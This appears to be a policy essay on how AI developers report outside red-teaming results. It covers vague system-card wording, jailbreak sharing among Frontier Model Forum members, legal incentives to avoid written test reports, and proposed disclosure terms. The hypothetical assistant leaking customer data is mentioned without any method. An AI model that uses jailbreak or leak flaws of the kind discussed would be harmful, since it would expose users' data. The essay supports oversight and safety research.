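OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it reports outside testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". This wording gives OpenAI much discretion over which findings to publish. If five groups tested a model and two found serious problems, OpenAI could describe only the other three groups' results in the card without stating anything false. OpenAI may never have done this, but someone reading only the card couldn't tell.

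Separate reports from the testers make such omissions easier to spot. Having both accounts also helps when the tester's is less clear. When a reader asked which version of GPT-5 METR had tested, Sato replied that OpenAI's system card was clearer on this than METR's report.

A more useful system card would name every outside group that tested the model, including those whose results the developer disputes. For each group, it would list the model version tested, the testing dates, the access the group had, and whether it has published a report. None of this would help an attacker. A group that wanted to remain anonymous could appear as an unnamed tester, so readers would still know how many groups tested the model.

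System cards and risk reports seldom include enough detail to be as useful to other developers as they could be. Cotra often talks to company researchers who study rivals' documents to learn how those rivals train and monitor their models.

### Sharing findings between competitors

In 2025 the member companies of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities that are particular to the most advanced AI. One member can therefore warn the others about a jailbreak without making it public.

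The agreement suits findings that other developers need in detail and attackers would like to have. It doesn't help companies outside the Forum or businesses that run open models on their own computers. Outsiders also cannot tell how often members use it. Cotra writes that privately sharing detailed information with competitors is very hard, socially and legally, and that earlier attempts to share evidence between laboratories proved very difficult. Cotra was referring to evidence on risk in general, so a warning about one jailbreak may be easier to share.

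Even so, companies have little incentive to share. A company that shares a jailbreak admits a weakness to its rivals and saves them the work of finding it, and it benefits only if they share their own findings in return. The Forum could show whether they do by publishing each year how many findings members shared, how many recipients tested their own models, and how long the fixes took. These figures would not reveal any attack or any company's secrets. If they showed almost no sharing or testing, governments would have a good reason to require a different channel.

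### When a written record becomes evidence

Fear of lawsuits may keep some findings from reaching any audience. Suppose one of the email firm's testers writes in March that the assistant will leak customer data. The firm launches the assistant in April, and in May a criminal gets hold of a customer's details. The customer can use the March report to argue that the firm knew about the danger. That would be harder to prove if the tester had given the warning only in conversation.

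Hoping to keep test results out of court, a cautious lawyer might ask testers to give them by telephone or send them to the legal department. Engineers would then have less information to help them reproduce the flaw, and nobody could forward the report to another affected company. There is no direct evidence that AI developers do this, but they have an incentive to, and outsiders would have trouble seeing the effects.

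Records can also protect a company. A company that could show it received a report, fixed the flaw and tested the fix would look much more careful than one with no records. The danger comes mainly from recording a problem and then ignoring it.

A US evidence rule prevents people from using a company's repair after an injury to prove that the company was negligent, partly so that companies aren't afraid to make repairs. The rule does not generally protect a test report written before anybody was hurt. Lawmakers could extend similar protection to red-teaming reports, but only for developers that fixed the flaw, or warned the people at risk, by a set date. Without that condition, the protection would deprive injured people of their best evidence against the most careless companies.

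### Terms that both sides could accept

Developers and outside testers disagree less about disclosure than their public arguments suggest. Their existing contracts and proposals already contain most of a workable rule:

- The finder gives the developer the complete finding through a secure channel, and the developer confirms that it has arrived.
- Other affected developers learn that the flaw exists, how severe it is, and enough about it to test their own models, through an intermediary if necessary.
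- Dangerous outputs stay with the people who need them to fix the flaw or judge the danger.
- The public learns by a default date that a serious flaw exists, and learns the method later or not at all.
- A tester may always state what it could not examine, what the developer removed, and whether its conclusions depend on the missing material.
- Somebody outside the developer's management receives the unredacted report.

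METR, Transluce and Apollo Research already have some version of the right to describe their limits, and OpenAI has agreed to give Transluce's full findings to the Safety and Security Committee. The default date would be harder to negotiate. Developers may need extensions because some fixes take longer than anyone expects, but researchers can fairly object that an extension without a limit could keep findings unpublished indefinitely. One compromise would be to allow extensions of 30 days at a time, each with a published reason.

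Who gets the final say on redactions will probably remain the hardest question to settle. A developer has good reason not to let an outsider publish its trade secrets. It might accept an independent reviewer who could read the redacted passages and publish an opinion on them, but not the passages themselves. With such a reviewer in METR's case, Anthropic could still have withheld the evidence, but readers would have learned whether someone outside the company thought that was necessary.
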